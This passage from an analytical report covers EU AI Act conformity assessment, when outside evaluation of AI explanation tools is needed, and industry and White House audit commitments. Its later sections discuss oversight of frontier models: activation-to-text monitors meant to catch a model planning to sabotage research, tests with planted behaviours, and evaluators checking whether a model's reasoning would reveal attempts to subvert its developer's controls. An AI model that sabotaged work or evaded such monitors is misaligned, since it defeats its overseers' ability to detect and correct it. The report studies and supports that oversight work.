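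If the lender starts using its model before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to the model only after a significant change in its design. It's unclear whether weekly retraining on new data counts as a significant change. The amendments' introductory text refers to systems whose design "remains unchanged", and the lender could argue that new data alone don't change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

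The postponement covers only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in any of them, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. An applicant who tried to use Article 86 before December 2027 would probably first have to argue about whether the system counts as high-risk yet, so she would do better to rely on data protection law if she can.

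### Article 43, step by step

A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out, and the answer depends on two kinds of technical specification. A **harmonised standard** is a European technical standard that the Commission, the EU's executive, has cited in the Official Journal. A system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A **common specification** is a substitute that the Commission can write if the standards are late or inadequate, and it creates the same presumption.

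A provider can find its procedure as follows:

1. Check whether the system falls under one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. If so, follow that law's procedure, which then includes the AI Act's requirements. Since July 2026 this comes first even if the system also appears in Annex III.
2. Otherwise, check whether the system is one of the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, which covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications can choose between assessing the system itself and using a notified body, an organisation officially designated for outside assessments. A provider that hasn't must use a notified body.
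3. If the system falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, assess it internally. These points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

The lack of a harmonised standard makes a notified body mandatory only for biometric systems, under Article 43(1). Article 43(2) assigns all systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to internal control and doesn't mention standards. Without a standard, the lender's vendor still assesses itself, but it loses the legal presumption of conformity and must describe in detail how else it met the requirements.

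A missing standard can also mean that a regulated product needs outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

Under **internal control**, set out in Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the AI system's design, development and later monitoring match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and must keep the declaration for ten years. Annex VI doesn't require the people who check and sign to be separate from those who built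 the system, so the provider could set up an independent internal team like the one Raji and colleagues proposed, or it could ask the tool's designer to sign.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can ask the provider for more evidence or tests, and must run suitable tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Leaving model access until last makes sense for most explanation tools, because an assessor can learn a lot from records and queries. But an assessor who wanted to randomise a model's weights or read its activations would first have to justify getting access.

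Annex VII also makes it harder for providers to seek out a lenient auditor. The provider must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. A rejected provider can still apply to another body, but that body will know about the refusal. A certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products.

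Under either procedure, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe its retraining in advance and never repeat the assessment, even if the factors that lead the model to refuse people changed over the years.

### Four cases

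| System | Duties start | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Biometric system, no standards available | 2 December 2027 | A notified body, usually of the provider's choice |
| Medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | A notified body under medical device law |
| Biometric system on the provider's own general-purpose model, no standards available | 2 December 2027 | A notified body acting for the Commission |

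**The hiring tool** ranks job applicants and gives a reason for each low ranking. It falls under point 4 of Annex III, so its provider assesses its own compliance, a procedure called internal control, whether or not standards exist. The employer must tell applicants it uses the tool, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86. The provider must document how employers can interpret the rankings, but the EU, unlike New York, doesn't require an outside audit.

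**The biometric system** identifies people from camera images as they enter a stadium, and highlights the parts of each face that supposedly produced the match. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, its provider must use a notified body. The provider can choose any body designated for such systems, unless the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, in which case a public regulator takes the notified body's place. The notified body could test whether the highlighted areas affect the match. If the Commission later cites suitable standards, the provider of a new system that applies them in full can choose internal control instead, so new standards would reduce the outside checking that the law requires.

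**The medical device** is software that marks possible tumours on scans. The Act treats it as high-risk only if medical device law already requires an outside assessment, as it does for most diagnostic software. As part of that assessment, the notified body also checks the software against the AI Act's requirements, with the same access to data and, as a last resort, to the model. It would have the right to ask whether the marked regions are the ones that led to the diagnosis.

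The new Article 43(3) lets existing notified bodies for medical devices assess compliance with the AI requirements if their independence and competence have already been verified. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The introductory text of the EU's amendments says the power to make these assessments lasts 18 months from July 2026. On that reading, it expires about six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so it would mostly help manufacturers that seek an early assessment.

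The amendments may also weaken the requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14. A device maker might then have different duties on explanations than a company that sells credit models.

**The last system** does the same job as the stadium system, but its provider built it on a general-purpose model it also developed. The July amendments give the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems of this kind. Under the new Article 75(1e), the Commission is also responsible for any outside assessment they need before going on the market. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body that acts on its behalf. If the body does poor work, the Commission can remove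 it from the assessment immediately.

The provider therefore doesn't choose its own assessor, as in the Gujarat experiment, but it still pays the notified body directly. This arrangement covers only systems that need an outside assessment, so a provider allowed to choose internal control under Article 43(1) could avoid it. It also wouldn't cover a bank that built a credit model on its own language model, because credit scoring doesn't need an outside assessment and the national financial supervisor remains responsible for banks.

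### Late standards and late assessors

The European Union's main stated reasons for the postponement in July 2026 were delays to the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The Commission had requested the standards from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in 2023. Their draft on transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is the most relevant to explanations. A finished standard creates no legal presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

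The standard could affect explanation tools more than the Act itself does, because it could specify whether and how a provider must test faithfulness, which the Act leaves open. That might be an improvement, but the standard might also require the same test for years. Picard's experiments showed that a tool's ranking can depend on details such as how the tester replaces deleted pixels. A standard that required several tests would be harder to exploit.

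Member states have also been slow to designate notified bodies. They can designate a body only for particular types of system, and the list of codes for these types wasn't part of the Act until the July amendments. An organisation that wants to assess the stadium system would need the code for remote biometric identification, and might add one for systems that process images. A shortage of notified bodies won't delay providers for most other uses in Annex III, because they don't need one.

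### Objections to internal control

Before the Act became law, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would in effect write the rules, and that providers would then assess themselves against them. If the standards are vague about explanations, the lender's vendor will interpret them in its own favour.

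A declaration of conformity also tells a reader very little. A provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk system without one, so good and bad systems on the market will nearly all have one. Suppose that 99 per cent of systems with a good explanation tool get a declaration, and 95 per cent of those with a bad one. A reader who started at even odds should then be only about 51 per cent confident in a tool inside a system that has a declaration:

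0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

These figures are invented. Internal control may still help by making providers examine systems they would otherwise have sold untested, but the applicant can't learn much from the CE marking on the lender's model.

Lawmakers gave a practical reason for internal control in the Act's introductory text. Professional certifiers know about product safety, but systems such as hiring software pose different risks, so lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment later to some or all of points 2 to 8, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Lawmakers had a fair reason to start slowly, but the Commission will have trouble judging how well internal control works unless somebody rechecks a sample of the assessments.

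**Regulators' access** is the strongest reply to the critics. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products already on sale, gets full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. With the code and the records, a regulator could find out which explanation method the lender ran and with what settings. Article 74 doesn't mention a model's learned parameters, and source code doesn't normally include them, so a regulator that wanted them would probably have to rely on its general powers under product safety law.

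The lender's regulator is normally the national financial supervisor. The applicant can complain to it under Article 85, which requires the supervisor to take her complaint into account in its work but doesn't guarantee an investigation. New York's experience with complaints about hiring software suggests that few people will complain.

She may have a better chance with an equality body, a public authority that enforces discrimination law. Under Article 77, such bodies can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. The authority could then test pairs of applications that differ only in postcode.

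**Fines** give providers a reason to take internal control seriously. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The maximum is therefore €150 million for a bank with a turnover of €5 billion, and €300,000 for a small software firm with a turnover of €10 million. Giving regulators or notified bodies misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. The effect of these fines depends on the chance of getting caught. If the small firm thinks that chance is 1 per cent, its expected fine is at most €3,000, which is probably less than the cost of a decent test of its explanation tool.

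**Registration** gives outsiders some information they can check. Providers of most Annex III systems must enter them in an EU database, with a short description of the inputs and operating logic, a copy of the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A consumer group could therefore read what the lender's vendor tells its customers about explanations and compare this with the refusal letters. It couldn't see the test reports, because those are in the technical documentation, not the database. Entries on law enforcement and migration are not public.

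A provider that considers its Annex III system too low-risk to fall under the high-risk rules must also register it. In July, the European Union removed one of the more useful parts of the registration entry, a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on and give regulators its full reasoning on request. The lender can't use this exemption, because a system that profiles people for one of the listed uses always counts as high-risk.

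### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

The Act's independence rules for notified bodies, which carry out outside assessments, are strict in some respects. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The rule on competitors would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from certifying each other's systems. The body and its assessment staff can't help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that might compromise their judgement. The body must also have liability insurance and enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI.

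Osborne Clarke's text of the article does not limit the share of a notified body's income that can come from one client, and it does not require a provider to change bodies after some years. The provider usually chooses and pays the body, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

The best-known example of a notified body missing a serious fraud involves the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. Its notified body was the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The facts appear in *Schmitt*, a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone.

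Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown which silicone it was buying. The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. It left compensation largely to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards other patients.

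PIP was one company committing deliberate fraud, so the case doesn't show how often notified bodies fail. It is relevant to explanations because PIP's paperwork described a product it wasn't making. A lender could similarly show the assessor one model and use another. Its stored decisions could reveal the switch, just as PIP's invoices might have revealed the fraud.

Annex VII lets notified bodies look for such evidence. They can enter the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and they must carry out periodic audits, during which they can run more tests. But the annex doesn't mention surprise visits. The EU has required them at least once every five years for makers of higher-risk medical devices since it reformed the law after the PIP scandal. That rule would apply to the maker of the tumour software but not to the maker of the stadium system.

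### Outside audits of platforms and general-purpose models

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, relies much more on outside auditors than the AI Act does. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Among other things, the audit checks whether a platform tells users the main factors that determine which posts or products it recommends. An outsider therefore has to check a social network's account of why it shows people certain videos, but not a lender's account of why it refused a loan. The EU treats the platforms differently because of their size and influence on society, not because of the harm that a bad explanation does to one person.

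The audit rules also address some pressures that Article 31 doesn't, although the platform still chooses its auditor. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. It must also publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

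The two laws overlap when a large platform contains a high-risk AI system. Under the European Union's amendments, checks of such a system start with the platform's own risk assessments and these audits. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have different duties, which include evaluating their models for serious risks to society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early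 for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could apply fairly often because there are few specialists.

These evaluators look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They would have reason to examine an explanation tool if the developer used it as evidence of safety, for instance by citing descriptions of Claude's activations to argue that the model wasn't hiding anything. The code doesn't create a general check on explanation tools. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity, whereas following a harmonised standard would.

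The Commission can also examine these models itself. Its powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under Article 92, it can request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The July amendments go further for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as the last of the four cases, by letting the Office appoint outside auditors and order a company to explain its system. These powers come closest to letting a public authority choose who checks an explanation, but they cover few of the systems that make decisions about individuals.

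The AI Office may not have the staff to use these powers often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process, and allow it to recover enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. Neither provision helps the applicant, whose complaint would go to a national financial supervisor. That supervisor has its own budget and may well have no staff who have tested an explanation tool.

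## When third-party evaluation is needed

Under the EU AI Act, a system's purpose mainly determines who checks it, so a provider may assess its own hiring tool even if thousands of people rely on the reasons it gives. For explanation tools, it makes more sense to base that choice first on the people who rely on them. Outside evaluation is necessary when someone has to rely on a tool they can't check and nothing the developer could release would settle whether it works.

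The loan applicant's case meets all three conditions. She has to use the lender's list to decide whether to appeal, she can't run the model, and the lender can't publish the customer files needed to check its work. An Anthropic engineer who uses the activation-to-text tool to look for faulty training examples also relies on it, but can check each lead against the training data. A researcher choosing between sparse autoencoder designs can download them and test them on artificial activations with known features.

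Publishing evidence is usually better than appointing an evaluator if publication would settle the matter, because it costs less and lets several people look for different faults. But some evidence can't be published. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the company's safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so Anthropic shows it to outside evaluators, who report their conclusions. That's a good reason to use outsiders, although a company could also call a result commercially sensitive when it is only embarrassing.

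### Four criteria, and how each can mislead

The obvious criterion is how much harm a false explanation could do, and whether anyone could undo it. This harm can be much smaller than the harm from a wrong decision. A missed case of sepsis can kill, but false reasons displayed by the warning software will do little damage if nurses ignore them and examine every patient. The alarm would still need testing, but the explanations might not. A false explanation can also make a decision harder to reverse. A lender could approve a refused loan the next day, but a false list of reasons hides the applicant's grounds for appeal, so the refusal will probably stand.

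The developer's gain from a flattering explanation also matters. The lender benefits if the postcode stays off the list, which is a reason to distrust its tests. A public agency that allocates housing may gain very little from hiding why it turned a family down, but it could still give false reasons because it used SHAP with unsuitable settings, and someone who looked only for conflicts of interest would miss this.

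Appointing an evaluator is less necessary if other people can repeat the developer's test. But repeating a weak test mostly reproduces its result. Huang and colleagues found the errors in OpenAI's neuron explanations only by designing a different test. Nobody may repeat a test even if anyone could.

Finally, an explanation deserves more scrutiny if someone uses it as evidence that a system is safe or legal. The lender would do this if it answered a discrimination claim by pointing out that the postcode wasn't on the list. But a company can avoid this criterion by not citing the tool. If its engineers use a monitor to choose which of a million conversations a person reads, they depend on that monitor even if no safety document mentions it. And if a company cites an explanation alongside ten stronger pieces of evidence, evaluating the explanation would hardly affect the conclusion.

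### Weighing the benefit against the cost

A simple rule is to buy an outside evaluation when

(r₀ − r₁) × H > C

where r₀ is the chance that people will rely on a bad tool without the evaluation, r₁ is the chance that they will with it, H is the harm if they do, and C is the cost.

In the earlier invented example, half of all tools are bad, the supplier passes 60 per cent of the bad ones and the outside tester passes 15 per cent. The chance that people rely on a bad tool is 30 per cent if they trust the supplier and 7.5 per cent if they trust the outside tester. If the harm is €2 million, the evaluation saves an expected €450,000, well worth its €150,000 cost. If the harm is €200,000, it saves only €45,000 and isn't worth buying. The evaluation breaks even when the harm is about €667,000.

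Suppose a false list costs the average applicant €500, because she takes a more expensive loan elsewhere instead of appealing. False lists would then cause €2 million of harm at a national bank with 4,000 affected applicants, but €200,000 at a small lender with 400, so the bank might need an evaluation when a small lender with the same software doesn't. Ten such lenders would account for €2 million of harm between them, so an evaluation would be worth buying if they shared the cost. They could share only the evaluation of the method, and someone would still have to check that each lender used it honestly.

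An outsider may also reject good tools. In the example, the supplier fails 5 per cent of good tools and the outsider fails 10 per cent, so the chance of losing a good tool rises from 2.5 to 5 per cent. If losing one would cost €1 million, perhaps because lenders would go back to vaguer letters, the increase adds an expected loss of €25,000. At the higher level of harm, the evaluation is still worth €275,000 more than it costs.

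The result depends much more on how well the outsider can recognise a bad tool. An outsider who passed half of the bad tools would lower the chance of relying on one only from 30 to 25 per cent. Even with €2 million at stake, that would save €100,000, which is less than the evaluation costs. For the evaluation to be worth its cost, the outsider would have to pass fewer than 45 per cent of bad tools, and one using a weaker test of faithfulness might not manage that. However, the supplier may pass more bad tools than the example assumes. If it passed 85 per cent, roughly the rate the DNA study implies for developers there, the break-even harm would fall to about €430,000.

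The rule works badly for harm to people's rights. If a lender refuses a woman because of her ethnic background, the extra interest she pays elsewhere doesn't measure the wrong, and any price a regulator put on it would be arbitrary. It may help to calculate the cost of preventing each false explanation instead. Suppose a bad tool would mislead all 1,000 people whom a lender refuses while using it. The evaluation then prevents an expected 225 false explanations, at about €667 each. It's easier to debate whether sparing someone a false reason for a refusal is worth €667 than to put a price on discrimination. A regulator could also skip the calculation and require an evaluation for every tool that explains decisions about credit, jobs or housing. That would be simpler and harder to manipulate, but it would waste money on some very small lenders.

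### Four cases

The table applies the criteria to four kinds of tool.

| Tool | Harm from a false explanation | Developer's or user's gain | Can others repeat the tests? | Evidence of safety or legality? | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source debugging library | Wasted time | Reputation | Yes | Rarely | Unnecessary |
| Lender's refusal letters | Lost appeals, hidden discrimination | Fewer legal claims | No | Yes, in a dispute | Necessary |
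| Hiring tool | Lost jobs | Sales, fewer legal claims | Usually not | Yes, in a dispute | Necessary |
| Frontier laboratory's internal monitor | Possibly catastrophic | Permission to use or release a model | No | Yes | Necessary, but hard to do well |

Someone who uses the debugging library can fix the suspected cause and see whether the bug goes away. A false lead might waste an afternoon, so this use doesn't need third-party evaluation. But if a bank prints the same library's output in its refusal letters, a third party should check how the bank uses it.

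The lender's evaluation can be small. If the audit outlined earlier cost €20,000 and was as reliable as the hypothetical outside tester, it would be worth buying once the harm passed about €89,000, or €500 for each of 178 applicants. Most lenders would reach that number, so cost rarely justifies having no outside check. Cost is a better reason not to commission new research on SHAP, which a regulator or a group of lenders could pay for instead.

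The harm from a hiring tool is harder to reverse. By the time a rejected candidate has shown that the tool's reasons for the rejection were false, someone else probably has the job. One vendor may also supply the same tool to hundreds of employers, which spreads any fault widely but makes a single evaluation good value. Neither the AI Act nor New York City's law requires an outsider to check the reasons such a tool gives.

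The **internal monitor** is the hardest case. Suppose a laboratory argues that it can safely let a model do its research because a monitor turns the model's activations into text and would reveal any plan to sabotage the work. All four criteria favour an outside evaluation. The rule does too, but when the potential loss is this large, it would justify nearly any evaluation, including a poor one. If a failure could cost €10 billion, an evaluation that lowered the chance of relying on a bad monitor by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth €10 million.

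A poor evaluation could make things worse if the laboratory took a pass as a reason to drop another safeguard, because it would then depend more heavily on a monitor that nobody had properly tested. An evaluator would do better to report which planted behaviours the monitor caught and missed than to give a simple pass. Those results would make the laboratory's confidence in the monitor easier to challenge, though they wouldn't settle whether it can catch behaviours that arise naturally.

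### The arguments over cost and immaturity

The lender pays for an evaluation, but the applicants suffer most of the harm from a bad tool. A lender that considers only its own costs may therefore decline an evaluation that the rule recommends. Several people made this kind of argument in a public consultation on AI accountability that NTIA reported on in March 2024. The consultation covered AI systems in general, but most of the arguments also apply to explanation tools.

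NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) quotes a commenter, Farley, who thought market incentives probably favour lax audits, if they affect audits at all. Protofect, another commenter, said companies have little incentive to commission external audits unless the law or their clients demand it. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, considered voluntary evaluations insufficient and wanted mandatory audits.

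Business groups mostly disagreed. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted the government to let industry assess itself. The Developers Alliance said accountability measures should be voluntary and companies should assess their own risks. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments would be enough on some issues, including testing before release.

The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre objected to the cost of an audit, which it put at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group replied that this is modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both could be right, because an audit that is a minor expense for a frontier laboratory might cost a small lender more than its whole credit model. NTIA lists some ways to reduce the cost, such as sharing the work of writing standards and limiting auditors to specific questions instead of giving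 them all the underlying data. Limiting the questions would work well for checking whether a decision changes when only the postcode changes.

The other main objection was that auditing is immature. HRPA opposed, for the time being, any requirement for outside audits of AI used in employment, because accepted standards for measuring bias didn't yet exist. It also worried that audits might increase mistrust or violate intellectual property rights. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a group of American health insurers, called third-party audits "immature as a mechanism to detect or mitigate adverse bias". Those comments are a few years old, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are still changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

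This objection has some force when the question is whether an explanation method is valid, since an outsider with poor tests may not be worth the money. It has much less force when the question is whether the method was used honestly, because an auditor doesn't need a new standard to rerun SHAP on the applicant's file and compare the result with her letter. If nobody has a good test of an explanation method, the developer doesn't have one either, which is a reason to rely less on the method rather than to trust the developer's assessment of it.

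NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) quotes the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which argued that frameworks built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the biggest companies, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. The groups were especially critical of audits by companies themselves or their contractors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could easily happen with refusal letters if a lender used a certificate for its SHAP calculations to dismiss complaints about postcodes.

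Other proposals were compromises. BSA, a software industry group, favoured mandatory impact assessments by developers and deployers. The accounting firm PwC suggested that companies should have to disclose any outside assurance or explain that nobody had done any accountability work. A rule like PwC's might require the lender to say in its refusal letter that no outsider had checked the reasons. That would cost almost nothing, and the applicant would at least know how much weight to give them. This disclosure is a good minimum for tools that don't justify a full evaluation, though PwC would also gain from a rule that encourages companies to buy assurance.

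NTIA recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluation. It thought independent evaluation might be necessary for the riskiest systems and might have to be required by law. This is close to the rule above, but it leaves open which systems count as the riskiest and who decides.

Researchers who call for mandatory evaluation have mostly focused on the largest models. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, told NTIA that developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt for many uses) should have to commission third-party audits before and after deployment. Shevlane, whose work NTIA also quotes, suggested that regulation could guarantee outside researchers and auditors a minimum period of access to a frontier model before its release. Like Brundage and colleagues' plan for frontier companies, these proposals would help with the internal monitor but not with the lender.

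In the consultation, Anthropic also supported requiring developers to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, before releasing a system. The recommendation is fairly credible because the requirement would have imposed costs on Anthropic too, although a large company can bear such costs more easily than a small competitor.

### The Frontier Model Forum's position

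The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, thinks the right kind of outside assessment depends on the context. It describes three purposes. *Confirmation* checks the developer's own tests, *robustness* uses different methods to test the same claim, and *supplementation* provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model with capabilities far below dangerous levels, while a model close to those levels might also need robustness testing.

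Confirmation and robustness tests can catch different problems with explanation tools. Confirmation can include rerunning a test, checking whether it measures the right thing, or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Rerunning the lender's SHAP calculation would reveal whether the list was invented, but measuring how wrong OpenAI's neuron explanations were took a robustness test.

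The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each kind of confirmation has gaps. Rerunning a test requires a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Even then, results may differ because frontier models can give different answers to the same prompt. A design review can't detect mistakes in how someone carried out the test. A document review covers how a system is supposed to work, but the system may behave differently under stress.

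The Forum lists several factors that should determine the mix, including the model's capabilities, how people will use it, the specific risks and the developer's existing expertise. It leaves out how much the developer gains from a good result. This is a serious omission because a developer with excellent staff may need no help with its tests and still have trouble persuading anyone else of the results. The Forum also describes what developers may do "where appropriate", so in practice its members would decide for themselves when they needed an outside evaluator. A regulator could still use the distinction between the three purposes to specify what an evaluator should do.

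### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place the White House's December announcement lists SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

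1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

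The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration in December. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that they are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for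 finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor of its own choice by the deadline, even if nobody outside saw a result for years.

Mascellino's description of the accord doesn't mention explanation tools. Going by that description, an auditor would have a reason to examine one only if the company used it as a control. Anthropic's monitors that turn activations into text would probably qualify, since the company uses them to watch its models, but a tool it used only for research papers or debugging would not. The accord wouldn't cover a lender's explanation software at all.

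The first assessments give a better idea of what auditors might examine. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November and, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the subject as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Three of the four projects come close to evaluating explanation or audit tools:

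- Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether a model's reasoning would give it away if it tried to subvert its developer's controls. This tests written reasoning as a source of evidence, although it doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful in general.
- METR has provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors, after an earlier exercise in which it tried to find their weaknesses.
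- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, to find out how well they capture behaviours such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI uses those tests to audit its models, so Transluce will be auditing the developer's audit tools.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will use its own interpretability software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's software is also an explanation tool, so someone would still have to evaluate the software before OpenAI could fairly cite Goodfire's findings as evidence of safety.

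The evaluators won't see everything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

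In return, Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, including anything OpenAI refused to confirm and any question Apollo couldn't assess. This right is valuable for an evaluator of explanation tools because, if OpenAI didn't let Apollo see how often a monitor had missed something, Apollo could tell readers that it had been unable to check, rather than leave them to take its silence as approval.
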